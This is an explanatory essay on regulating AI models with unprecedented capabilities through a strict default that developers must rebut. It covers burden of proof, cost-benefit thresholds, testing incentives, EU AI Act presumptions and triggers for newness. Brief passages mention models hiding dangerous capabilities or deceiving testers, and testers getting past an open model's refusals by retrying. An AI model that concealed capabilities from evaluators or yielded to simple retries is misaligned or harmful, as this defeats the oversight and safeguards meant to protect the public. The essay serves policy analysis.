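# Default High-Risk Treatment of Unprecedented AI Capabilities

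## What is default high-risk treatment?

Default high-risk treatment is a proposed rule for AI models that can do something no earlier available system could do, or could do only much less well. Such a model starts under the strictest controls that apply, and its developer must produce convincing evidence before they are eased. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, but not to the public. Nobody knew how dangerous a wide release would have been. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on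 a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, but the institute could not tell whether it would get into a well-defended network.

### Some terms

Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Because the frontier moves, a definition based on size soon becomes outdated, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for parameter count or training compute. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) included any model that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone had found them yet, because many of the precautions it discusses have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has such capabilities.

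A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can help cause serious harm. In one common kind, the capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous ones, and checking who the users are.

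Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. A model that recites a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. So a high score on a capability evaluation is a reason to suspect uplift but doesn't prove it.

### The five parts of the rule

The rule needs a trigger, a test for whether a model falls under it. In April 2026 Anthropic relied on its own judgement that the model was a leap. Two months later, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). Epoch could not separate the model's skill at finding flaws from the effect of the surge of money that Project Glasswing had put into the search. A trigger that required a leap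 in both skills might not have covered the model.

The starting controls restrict who may use the model, require safeguards, oblige the developer to report what it learns, and protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objects to rules that begin on release day because a company's own staff can misuse a powerful model and storing one creates a target for theft. Starting controls that covered only public access would not address either risk.

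Default high-risk treatment puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the Glasswing case, Anthropic both produced the evidence and judged it. Under a legally binding rule, someone else would judge the evidence. Governments can also impose their own restrictions, as Washington did on new models in 2026.

The evidence standard sets what kind of evidence counts and how much is enough. When Anthropic announced the model, it said it wanted safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs" before wide release. This indicated the kind of evidence needed, but Anthropic gave no figure for how often the safeguards had to work. More demanding proposals call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

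The last part is a procedure for down-classification, the formal decision to move a capability to lighter controls. It has to specify who may apply, who decides, and whether to lift the controls all at once or in stages. For example, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June 2026 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened three tiers of access for which security professionals could apply.

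Without that last part, the rule would become a permanent high-risk label, which is close to what the European Union's AI Act imposes. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, legislators sorted AI systems into risk levels by an abstract assessment made in advance, and a high-risk system must meet mandatory requirements before it goes on the market. A developer who meets them may sell the system, but it remains high-risk however well it behaves. The Act does treat the systems on its list of sensitive uses as only "initially" high-risk, and it leaves a provider some room to argue that a particular system does not belong in the class. But it applies the label because of the kind of use, whereas default high-risk treatment applies it because too little is known about the capability, so the controls should loosen as more is learned.

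### Two burdens under one name

"Burden of proof" has two meanings that lawyers took a long time to separate, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is a duty to present evidence. A party who bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The difference mattered in this case because the US Department of Labor had been awarding benefits to sick miners and injured dock workers whenever the evidence was balanced. The Court held that federal law put the burden of persuasion on the person making the claim.

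Which side bears the burden of proof can decide a case, as happened in the dispute over a disabled boy's schooling that led to the US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the school district. After a higher court said the burden lay with the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence exactly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

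The two burdens can also fall on different parties in AI policy. A government could require every developer to hand over its test results and still have to demonstrate danger itself before restricting anything. Default high-risk treatment puts both burdens on the developer, and the second matters more because the government can then restrict a capability without first proving it dangerous.

A trial from 2025 can serve as a test case. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the ordinary internet or the internet plus the leading chatbots of the time, without their safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the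 core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the novices' chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by about two and a half.

Suppose a regulator has to decide from this trial alone whether those chatbots may be released to the public without biology filters. If the models are unrestricted by default, the regulator must show that they give uplift. The trial does not show this, so the filters stay off. If the models are restricted by default, the developer must show that any uplift is small. The trial does not show this either, because the upper limit is 2.62, so the filters stay on.

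The evidence standard can change the answer again. On these figures, a developer would pass if it had to rule out a threefold uplift but fail if it had to rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a second, post hoc analysis, which estimated a likely 1.42-fold effect on a typical task and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Even under a free start, a regulator who needed only to show that some uplift was more likely than not could meet that standard with the 85.5% figure.

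*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* describes the burden of proof as a probability threshold. The court finds for the plaintiff only if it thinks the probability that the plaintiff's account is true exceeds the threshold, so at a threshold of 50%, the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Default high-risk treatment sets a low threshold for treating an AI capability as dangerous. A regulator who set it at 10% would keep controls in place until the evidence put the probability of serious harm below 10%. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

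In *Schaffer*, the US Supreme Court remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie, which would mean the burden of persuasion rarely decides a case. The burden matters more for new AI capabilities, because even careful studies like the Mythos test and the biology trial left open the question a regulator would most want answered. Some developers already act as if the burden were theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, although nobody had shown that the models gave novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, because the companies' tests could not rule it out.

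### From liability to ban

Default high-risk treatment is one of several ways to handle a product that may be dangerous, and they differ mostly in what happens while the danger is unknown.

| Regime | What the developer may do at the start | What happens if the evidence stays inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after release | Release to anyone | The model stays available, and people who suffer harm must prove their case in court |
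| Notification | Release after informing the government | The model stays available unless the government finds grounds to act |
| Rebuttable presumption | Operate under strict controls | The controls stay |
| Licensing | Release nothing without approval | No release |
| Ban | Release nothing | No release, and no evidence would change that |

Each approach has advocates or examples in AI. At the lenient end, AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers with their own money at stake would judge the risk. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting at a minimum, and discussed licences as a further step. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval before release, partly because frontier developers all build their models in much the same stages, which gives a regulator natural checkpoints. The EU bans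 certain AI practices outright, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

A rebuttable presumption is a classification that applies automatically unless evidence overturns it. For example, if a miner has black lung disease and has worked in the mines for at least ten years, US law presumes that mining caused the disease unless the employer shows otherwise. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

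Default high-risk treatment belongs in this middle row, but it starts out harsher than the European version, and its trigger is what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. Unlike a licensing regime, which holds back every model in its class until an official approves it, the default applies only to models with a new capability and lets some people use them from the first day. The Glasswing partners, for example, were searching their own code for flaws while the model was still closed to everyone else.

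### The argument of 2023

The claim that AI companies should carry the burden of proof is older than any of these models. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a forum post of 25 April 2023, Akash (2023) objected that people who tested language models tended to assume a model was safe if they found nothing dangerous. Akash wanted developers to have to convince a government or government-approved body that their models were safe, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

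The post gave several reasons. A permanent catastrophe would be far worse than getting the benefits some years late. Tests might miss dangerous capabilities, especially if the model has an incentive to hide them. Outside testers also have less money, expertise and access than the companies they check. *Schaffer* suggests an answer to that last point. The parents in that case argued that the school held all the information, and the US Supreme Court replied that the law already gave them the school's records and an independent evaluation. The same reply would apply to a regulator with full access to a model, though access would not supply the missing expertise.

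Commenters on *Reframing the burden of proof* objected to the word "proof". One agreed with the norm but preferred "burden of evidence", and expected that in practice a company would report how many resources it had spent trying to break the model and that it had found no problems. Another argued that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the proposal, on its most obvious reading, banned all AI development. On a looser reading, the same commenter argued, companies would either file a six-thousand-page document that only large firms could afford to write or prove something narrow, such as that a model never utters a racial slur. Akash had partly conceded the difficulty in a footnote, writing that there were as yet no concrete answers about what evidence would justify confidence "beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote also appears in the newsletter version, *Shifting the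 burden of proof*.

That phrase is the real weakness of the post, because it sets the standard used in criminal courts, which a developer could hardly meet. The burden can shift to developers without that standard. American administrative law ordinarily requires the party with the burden to show only that its case is more likely true than not. "Evidence" is still the better word for what a developer can supply, but "burden of evidence" has a drawback as a name for the whole duty, because legal writers a century ago suggested it for only the duty to produce evidence. A developer who bore only that duty could file an inconclusive study and go ahead.

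Within a year, the idea had appeared in a government publication. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, states that those who release AI systems "should be responsible for proving" that the systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points to mature high-risk industries where developers already bear this burden of proof.

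The 2023 thread raised another worry that better wording would not fix. A commenter quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who feared that regulators would settle early on a kind of test poorly suited to catching a model that deceives its testers, such as having an outside auditor observe the model's behaviour. If passing that test came to mean "safe", Hubinger thought, it could become nearly impossible to get companies to make a real effort to ensure their models were not deceptive.

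## When is a strict start worth its cost?

A regulator who has to act before the evidence is in may restrict a harmless model or release a very harmful one. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, a defence of strict rules for chemicals, calls the first kind of mistake a false positive, or Type I error, and the second a false negative, or Type II error. Every default makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. Sachs objects to treating a free start as neutral, because a free start assumes that the risk is zero until a government agency proves otherwise.

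### The break-even probability

A little algebra can weigh one error against the other. Let p be the probability that a new capability causes serious harm if the developer releases it freely, and let H be the cost of that harm. Strict controls cost C, which includes lost sales and the losses of honest users who go without the model, and they prevent a share e of the harm. A free release has an expected cost of p·H. Under controls, the expected cost is C plus the harm that gets through anyway, p·(1 − e)·H. The controls are the cheaper choice when

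C + p·(1 − e)·H < p·H

which simplifies to p > C/(e·H). The break-even probability is therefore p* = C/(e·H).

Suppose three months of restrictions would cost $200 million and would prevent half the damage from a feared $50 billion wave of cyberattacks. The break-even probability of the attacks is $200 million divided by $25 billion, or 0.8%. A regulator who puts the chance of the attacks at 1% should restrict the model, even though there is a 99% chance that the restrictions will prove unnecessary.

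The answer depends heavily on H, which is also the hardest number to estimate. With the same cost and effectiveness, the break-even probability is 40% for a harm of $1 billion and 0.04% for a harm of $1 trillion. A regulator's threshold of 10% would be the break-even point for a harm of about $4 billion. So two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about the default because one of them assumes a larger harm.

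The formula also leaves out how costs and harms are distributed. The developer bears much of the cost of the controls, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Sachs gives this kind of unfairness as one reason not to decide by cost-benefit analysis alone.

### When rivals catch up

Restrictions on one model prevent less harm if somebody else releases an equally capable model without them. If that happens after one month, and the harm would have built up evenly over the three months, the restrictions prevent only a third as much harm. So e falls from one half to one sixth, and the break-even probability rises to 2.4%. The regulator who put the risk at 1% should now leave the model unrestricted.

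But if the controls end on the day the rival's model comes out, two thirds of their cost also disappears, and the break-even probability returns to 0.8%. A capability that anyone can get elsewhere is no longer unprecedented, so a rule for unprecedented capabilities could consistently end the controls at that point.

Open-weight models are the hardest rivals to control because anyone can download and run their weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of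 four months in the first part of 2026.

The gap between open and closed models is wider in hacking than in general ability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in mid-2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put them four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short exercises in particular skills, and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, on which AISI had fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. By these estimates, a three-month restriction on a new hacking capability would usually end before an open model matched it, while one on general ability would end at about the same time as the closed models' lead.

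A rival can catch up faster in one skill than averages suggest. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 about two months after Fable 5 came out. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 at writing exploits. Z.ai at first gave the model only to selected security partners, so it did not immediately make American restrictions useless. Rivals with closed models can catch up even faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

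Raschka's figures also count the lead from the day a closed model becomes public, and he notes that the companies may have had equally good private models earlier. A developer who restricts a new capability from the day it appears in the lab therefore has a lead of more than 93 days, and waiting uses up some of it.

### The value of waiting

So far, this section has treated the choice to restrict or release a model as a one-time decision. In practice, a developer can lift a restriction later, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

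In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of difference, using the example of building on unspoilt land. They showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, keeping the other choice open has a value beyond the ordinary balance of costs and benefits, which economists call option value.

Using the earlier figures, a model with a 0.5% chance of causing the $50 billion harm is below the break-even probability. Its expected harm is $250 million. Three months of restrictions would prevent half of that, $125 million, at a cost of $200 million, so the regulator should not restrict the model. But if the developer spends the three months testing, and the tests would usually expose a dangerous model in time to keep it restricted, the share of harm prevented rises from 50% to 90%. The expected saving is then $225 million, which exceeds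 the $200 million cost. Keeping a dangerous model restricted for longer costs extra, but that happens in only about one case in 200. False alarms would cost more, and many of them could wipe out the gain.

In this example, the chance to learn is worth $100 million. It is worth nothing if nobody runs the tests, or if the regulator would lift the controls on the same date whatever the results. Option value therefore supports a delay only if the delay includes a testing programme.

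The case for a strict start is weaker when a model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it later. Withdrawal will not undo attacks that people have already carried out with the model, however. A strict start also limits what the developer can learn from release. A few dozen trusted companies can show how well a model finds flaws, but they are unlikely to show how criminals would try to misuse it. Opening access in stages, to a somewhat less trusted group each time, provides some of that information while the developer can still withdraw the model.

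### Who has a reason to test

The developer is usually best placed to find out how dangerous its model is. An information-forcing rule leaves the developer worse off until it produces the evidence. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described such rules in contract law in 1989 and called them "penalty defaults". If two American companies sign a sales contract without a price, a court will fill in a reasonable one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Companies therefore write the quantity down to make sure their contract is enforceable.

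*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applied the idea to American environmental law. For example, California's Proposition 65 requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A business that wants to drop the warning has to study the exposure.

A lenient default gives developers less reason to test. The developer may already sell its model, so a good test result gains it little, and a bad one brings new duties. Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) argues that American environmental laws similarly punish firms with extra regulation for investigating the harm they may be doing. Sachs uses Wagner's phrase "strategic ignorance" to describe how chemical manufacturers responded, and adds that the threat of lawsuits probably makes it worse, since a company's own research could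 later help the people suing it. AI developers do test their models voluntarily, because customers, staff and governments ask for results, so the incentive to avoid testing is weaker than this reasoning suggests. But a lenient default still discourages the tests most likely to bring bad news.

Under a strict default, a developer must pay for testing to qualify for lighter controls. Let T be the cost of testing, V the value of lighter controls to the developer, and q the chance of a favourable result. Testing pays when q·V > T. If testing costs $10 million and lighter controls are worth $100 million, a developer will test if it thinks the chance of a favourable result is above 10%. A small firm for which lighter controls are worth $5 million will not test, even if it is certain its model is harmless.

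Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, gave the example of a perfectly safe pesticide that never reaches the regulator because the tests for a licence cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to make only $19 million from the product. Huber thought such costs push industries towards big, general products, because approving one large nuclear power station costs less than approving two half its size. The same pressure would favour a general-purpose AI model over a specialised one. A regulator can reduce this pressure by paying for some of the tests or by asking less of small firms, much as the EU's chemicals law requires less data on substances made in small amounts.

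Testing speed also matters, because lighter controls are worth most while a developer is ahead. Suppose the $100 million would come in evenly over a four-month lead. If testing takes two of those months, only $50 million remains, and the developer will start only if its chance of success is at least 20%.

The inequality also affects which models developers submit for testing. If 80% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones would pass, then at the 10% threshold a developer who suspects that its model is dangerous won't pay for the test, so the decision to apply is some evidence of safety. If the strict controls are so burdensome that escaping them is worth $1 billion, the threshold drops to 1%, and testing becomes worthwhile even for that developer. Harsher starting controls therefore lead to more testing, but the submitted models are more dangerous on average, and the regulator has to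 rely more on the test.

The developer often helps design the test, which is a problem because a biased test can make it profitable to submit a dangerous model. With $100 million at stake, submitting the model to an unbiased test loses the developer $5 million on average. If the developer can soften the test so that the model passes half the time, submitting it gains $40 million on average, though the model is no safer. Biased AI tests are therefore a practical problem under a strict default, which rewards developers for favourable evidence. Only the evidence standard can ensure that this evidence is also true.

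### Does precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to strict defaults comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) attacks the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues that both acting and not acting carry risks. Long trials keep dangerous drugs off the market, but they also keep good drugs from patients who may die waiting. A regulator who tried to be cautious about everything would have to forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". On this view, people overlook the problem because they focus on new and vivid dangers and take everyday ones for granted.

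The Mythos Preview restrictions fit the pattern, because they kept the model away from attackers but also from every programmer outside Project Glasswing who might have used it to find and fix flaws. If attackers discover those flaws by other means, the restrictions will have left the programmers' users less safe.

Sachs defends a different version of the principle from the one Sunstein criticizes. The presumption in favour of regulation applies only to serious threats, and a company can overturn it without proving that the risk is zero. The starting controls can range from a ban to a warning label, and a legislature could let a company meet its burden of proof by showing that the benefits exceed the costs. Sachs also points out that the United States has worked this way for decades with new drugs and pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after more than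 100 studies and tests.

The American drug industry has remained highly innovative under these rules, which is good evidence that a strict default need not paralyse an industry. But we can learn little from this about what was lost, because nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed. Huber complained that American patients sometimes waited years for uniquely effective drugs that other countries had already approved.

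Sunstein's argument defeats a principle of caution about all risks at once, but Sachs doesn't defend one. Sachs accepts that lawsuits and informed consent often deal better with risks that affect few people, that licensing can invite political favouritism, and that a badly funded reviewer may provide only the appearance of oversight. Sunstein accepts that precaution can work as a kind of insurance. Their remaining dispute is mostly about the size of C, the cost of the controls. That cost should include the damage done by restricting a model, which can be large. If the Mythos restrictions had left flaws open that led to $1 billion in damage, the cost in the example would rise from $200 million to $1.2 billion and the break-even probability from 0.8% to 4.8%. If the cost exceeded the harm that the controls could prevent, the break-even probability would be above 100%, and no evidence of danger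 could justify the controls.

### Protecting older and worse products

Huber's main complaint was that American law treats new products more strictly than old ones. It screens new products before anyone may sell them, but lets old ones stay on the market until an agency proves they are unacceptably dangerous. The law on toxic chemicals, for example, treated those already in use more gently than new ones. There is a wide gap between "proven safe" and "proven dangerous", and an old product in that gap stays on the market while an equally risky new one is kept off it.

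This matters more if, as Huber argued, new products mostly replace older ones instead of simply adding to the risks people already face. The FDA once banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. It had no legal power to consider how that risk compared with the tens of thousands of injuries a year from exploding glass bottles. It approved the sweetener aspartame after ten years of delay, but could not lawfully have done so just because aspartame was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. Regulation's *Redistributing Risk* (1985) extended the point to electricity, where a new power station usually meets stricter standards and is further from towns than the old one whose output it replaces.

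Huber blamed politics for the double standard. People notice when a regulator takes away a product they use, but they don't miss one they have never had. Strict rules can also lead to stricter ones, because the public takes them as a sign of danger and asks for more. This could make a default that is supposed to be temporary hard to relax.

Huber's remedy was to judge a new product against the old one it would replace. The larger claim, that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than old ones, is supported only by a handful of striking cases, with no count of the others. But the remedy doesn't depend on that claim, since a comparison would also identify a new product that is worse.

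In AI, the older or less careful alternative is easy to find. Someone who cannot get a new closed model can use an open one, and AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its hacking tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Controls that send customers from a well-guarded new model to a poorly guarded open one may not help those customers.

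Huber's objection applies only to the model's other capabilities, because an unprecedented capability has no older, worse version for the controls to keep in use. If a new model also writes ordinary software with fewer mistakes, restricting the whole model keeps people on its less reliable predecessor. A developer can avoid much of this problem by restricting only the new capability, for example by releasing the model with a filter that blocks requests to write exploits. Such a filter would probably prevent less harm than keeping the model private. But if it cost $50 million instead of $200 million and prevented 40% of the harm instead of 50%, the break-even probability would fall from 0.8% to 0.25%.

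## What makes an AI capability unprecedented?

A regulator who wants to restrict only new capabilities needs a test for newness. There are four main candidates, and a regulator can apply two of them before a model exists.

| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large models, including harmless ones | Small models that perform like large ones |
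| Measured capability | After training and testing | Models that score above a set line | Skills that nobody tested |
| Comparison with existing tools | After a study with users | Models that let people do what they couldn't do before | Models that act without a user |
| Developer's size or spending | Before training | Everything a large company builds, including private models | Capable models from small companies |

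### How the triggers work

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers plan and pay for this computation in advance, so they know early whether a model will exceed a threshold. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Biden administration first used that figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to exceed it, in February 2025.

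The threshold of 10^26 training operations is only a rough guess at where danger might begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models above it to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They also describe o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, the model OpenAI released in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this type also do better when they get more computing time to answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Even the count is open to argument, because a company might or might not include failed training runs, or the computation one model uses to write training data for another.

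A trigger based on measured capability replaces the guess with a test result. AI developers' own thresholds mostly work this way, and so does the US government's classified benchmark for "covered frontier models". But the result arrives late and covers only the skills somebody thought to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that in 2025 experts still disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. That objection is weaker now, at least for hacking, because the AI Security Institute scores models on its exercises. The score still depends on how long the model may think and which tools it may use. Unless the regulator fixes both, a developer can stay under the threshold by testing the model with little thinking time or few tools.

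Comparing a model with the best existing tools measures uplift, so it comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "unprecedented". A model that finds the same flaws as existing scanning software may be a first among AI models, but it gives hackers nothing new. Such comparisons can be slow and inconclusive, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues was. The result also depends on the user, because a model may help a novice do something an expert can already do. If a model breaks into networks by itself, there is no user whose performance a study could compare with and without the model.

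The last trigger is the developer's size or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach and suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A rule for those firms would cover their small models and the ones they keep private, and it would not need rewriting whenever training methods changed. California's law combines two triggers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations but applies the strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

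A company's size does not show whether its latest model can do something new, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the trigger mainly so that governments can learn about the risks, and it suits that purpose well, but it would be a poor reason to restrict a particular model.

### How the EU classifies large models

The EU's AI Act already contains two rebuttable presumptions, one of which is that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, may still sell it but must assess and reduce those risks and protect the model against theft.

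Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the training compute threshold or of learning that it will. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts, so a notification can be due before there is a model to test.

The provider may send arguments with the notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The European Commission puts the burden of producing evidence on the provider. It expects benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture and training data. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are substantial enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the provider would lose. The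 provider has a right to see and respond to a draft of any rejection, but its duties apply in the meantime.

The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that somebody must keep assessing. The provider keeps its duties, which the safeguards help it meet. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead made better safeguards the condition for wide release. A default for new capabilities could combine both ideas by classifying models according to what they can do and allowing wider access to those with good safeguards.

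If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it provided turns out to be wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 sets no such timetable for a provider whose original arguments failed. Open models can match closed ones in about three months, so six months is a long wait.

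There appears to be no public record of a successful rebuttal, but this is weak evidence that none has succeeded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not its decisions on rebuttals, so a model whose provider's rebuttal had succeeded would be missing from the list.

The presumption has carried penalties only since 2 August 2026. From that date, the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

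### How the EU classifies sensitive uses

The Act's other presumption covers AI systems with a use listed in its Annex III, such as helping judges to interpret the law. Under *Article 6*, such a system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can rely on this exception if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. Sorting court filings into preset categories might qualify as a narrow procedural task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

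The provider makes this decision itself. It must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The law firm Freshfields calls this self-declaration. The provider must therefore produce evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone before going ahead. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose measurements that make their systems look less risky than they are. The danger is greater because the Commission has not prescribed a method for calculating the risk.

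In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It left both presumptions and the rules for rebutting them unchanged, but it weakened public scrutiny of the exemptions for sensitive uses. The original *Annex VIII* (2024) required a provider claiming an exemption to briefly summarize its reasons in the database, and the omnibus deleted that requirement. The provider still has to register the system and name the condition it relies on, so outsiders can see which exemption a company claimed but not why. An earlier version, which Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes, would have dropped the registration requirement too.

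The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already on the market by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The delay gives companies more time to bring systems to market under the exemption for older products, the kind of double standard Huber complained about.

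### A moving baseline

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase. A capability can therefore go from exceptional to ordinary within a year, even if what it lets people do hasn't changed.

Suppose that in 2029 a company trains a model with the same hacking skill that Mythos Preview had in April 2026. If the leading models are far ahead by then, the company could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission might agree. That could be sensible if anyone can already get that skill elsewhere. But the company would have shown only that its model was ordinary, not that it was safe. If the skill were still dangerous, the Commission would have to designate the model separately.

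The European test also covers models that "match" the frontier, so it includes the tenth model to reach it as well as the first. It therefore identifies leading models rather than new capabilities. A default for unprecedented capabilities has to compare each model with earlier ones, and the regulator must decide which of those count. If private models counted, Mythos Preview would have raised the baseline in April 2026, when the public couldn't yet use it. A second company could then have released an equally capable model to everyone, and the regulator would have had to treat its capabilities as already precedented. The baseline should therefore include only models the public can already use.

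### One large jump in five small steps

Whether a capability counts as unprecedented also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose a regulator uses a test of 100 hacking exercises and restricts any model that solves at least 15 more than the last public release. On 1 January, that release is the best public model and solves 20. A developer has a model that solves 70, which would trigger the controls if released. The developer instead releases five versions over five weeks, each solving 10 more exercises than the one before. None triggers the controls, although the fifth solves 50 more than the best public model did on 1 January.

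| Release | Exercises solved | Gain over the last release | Gain over 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 70 | 10 | 50 |

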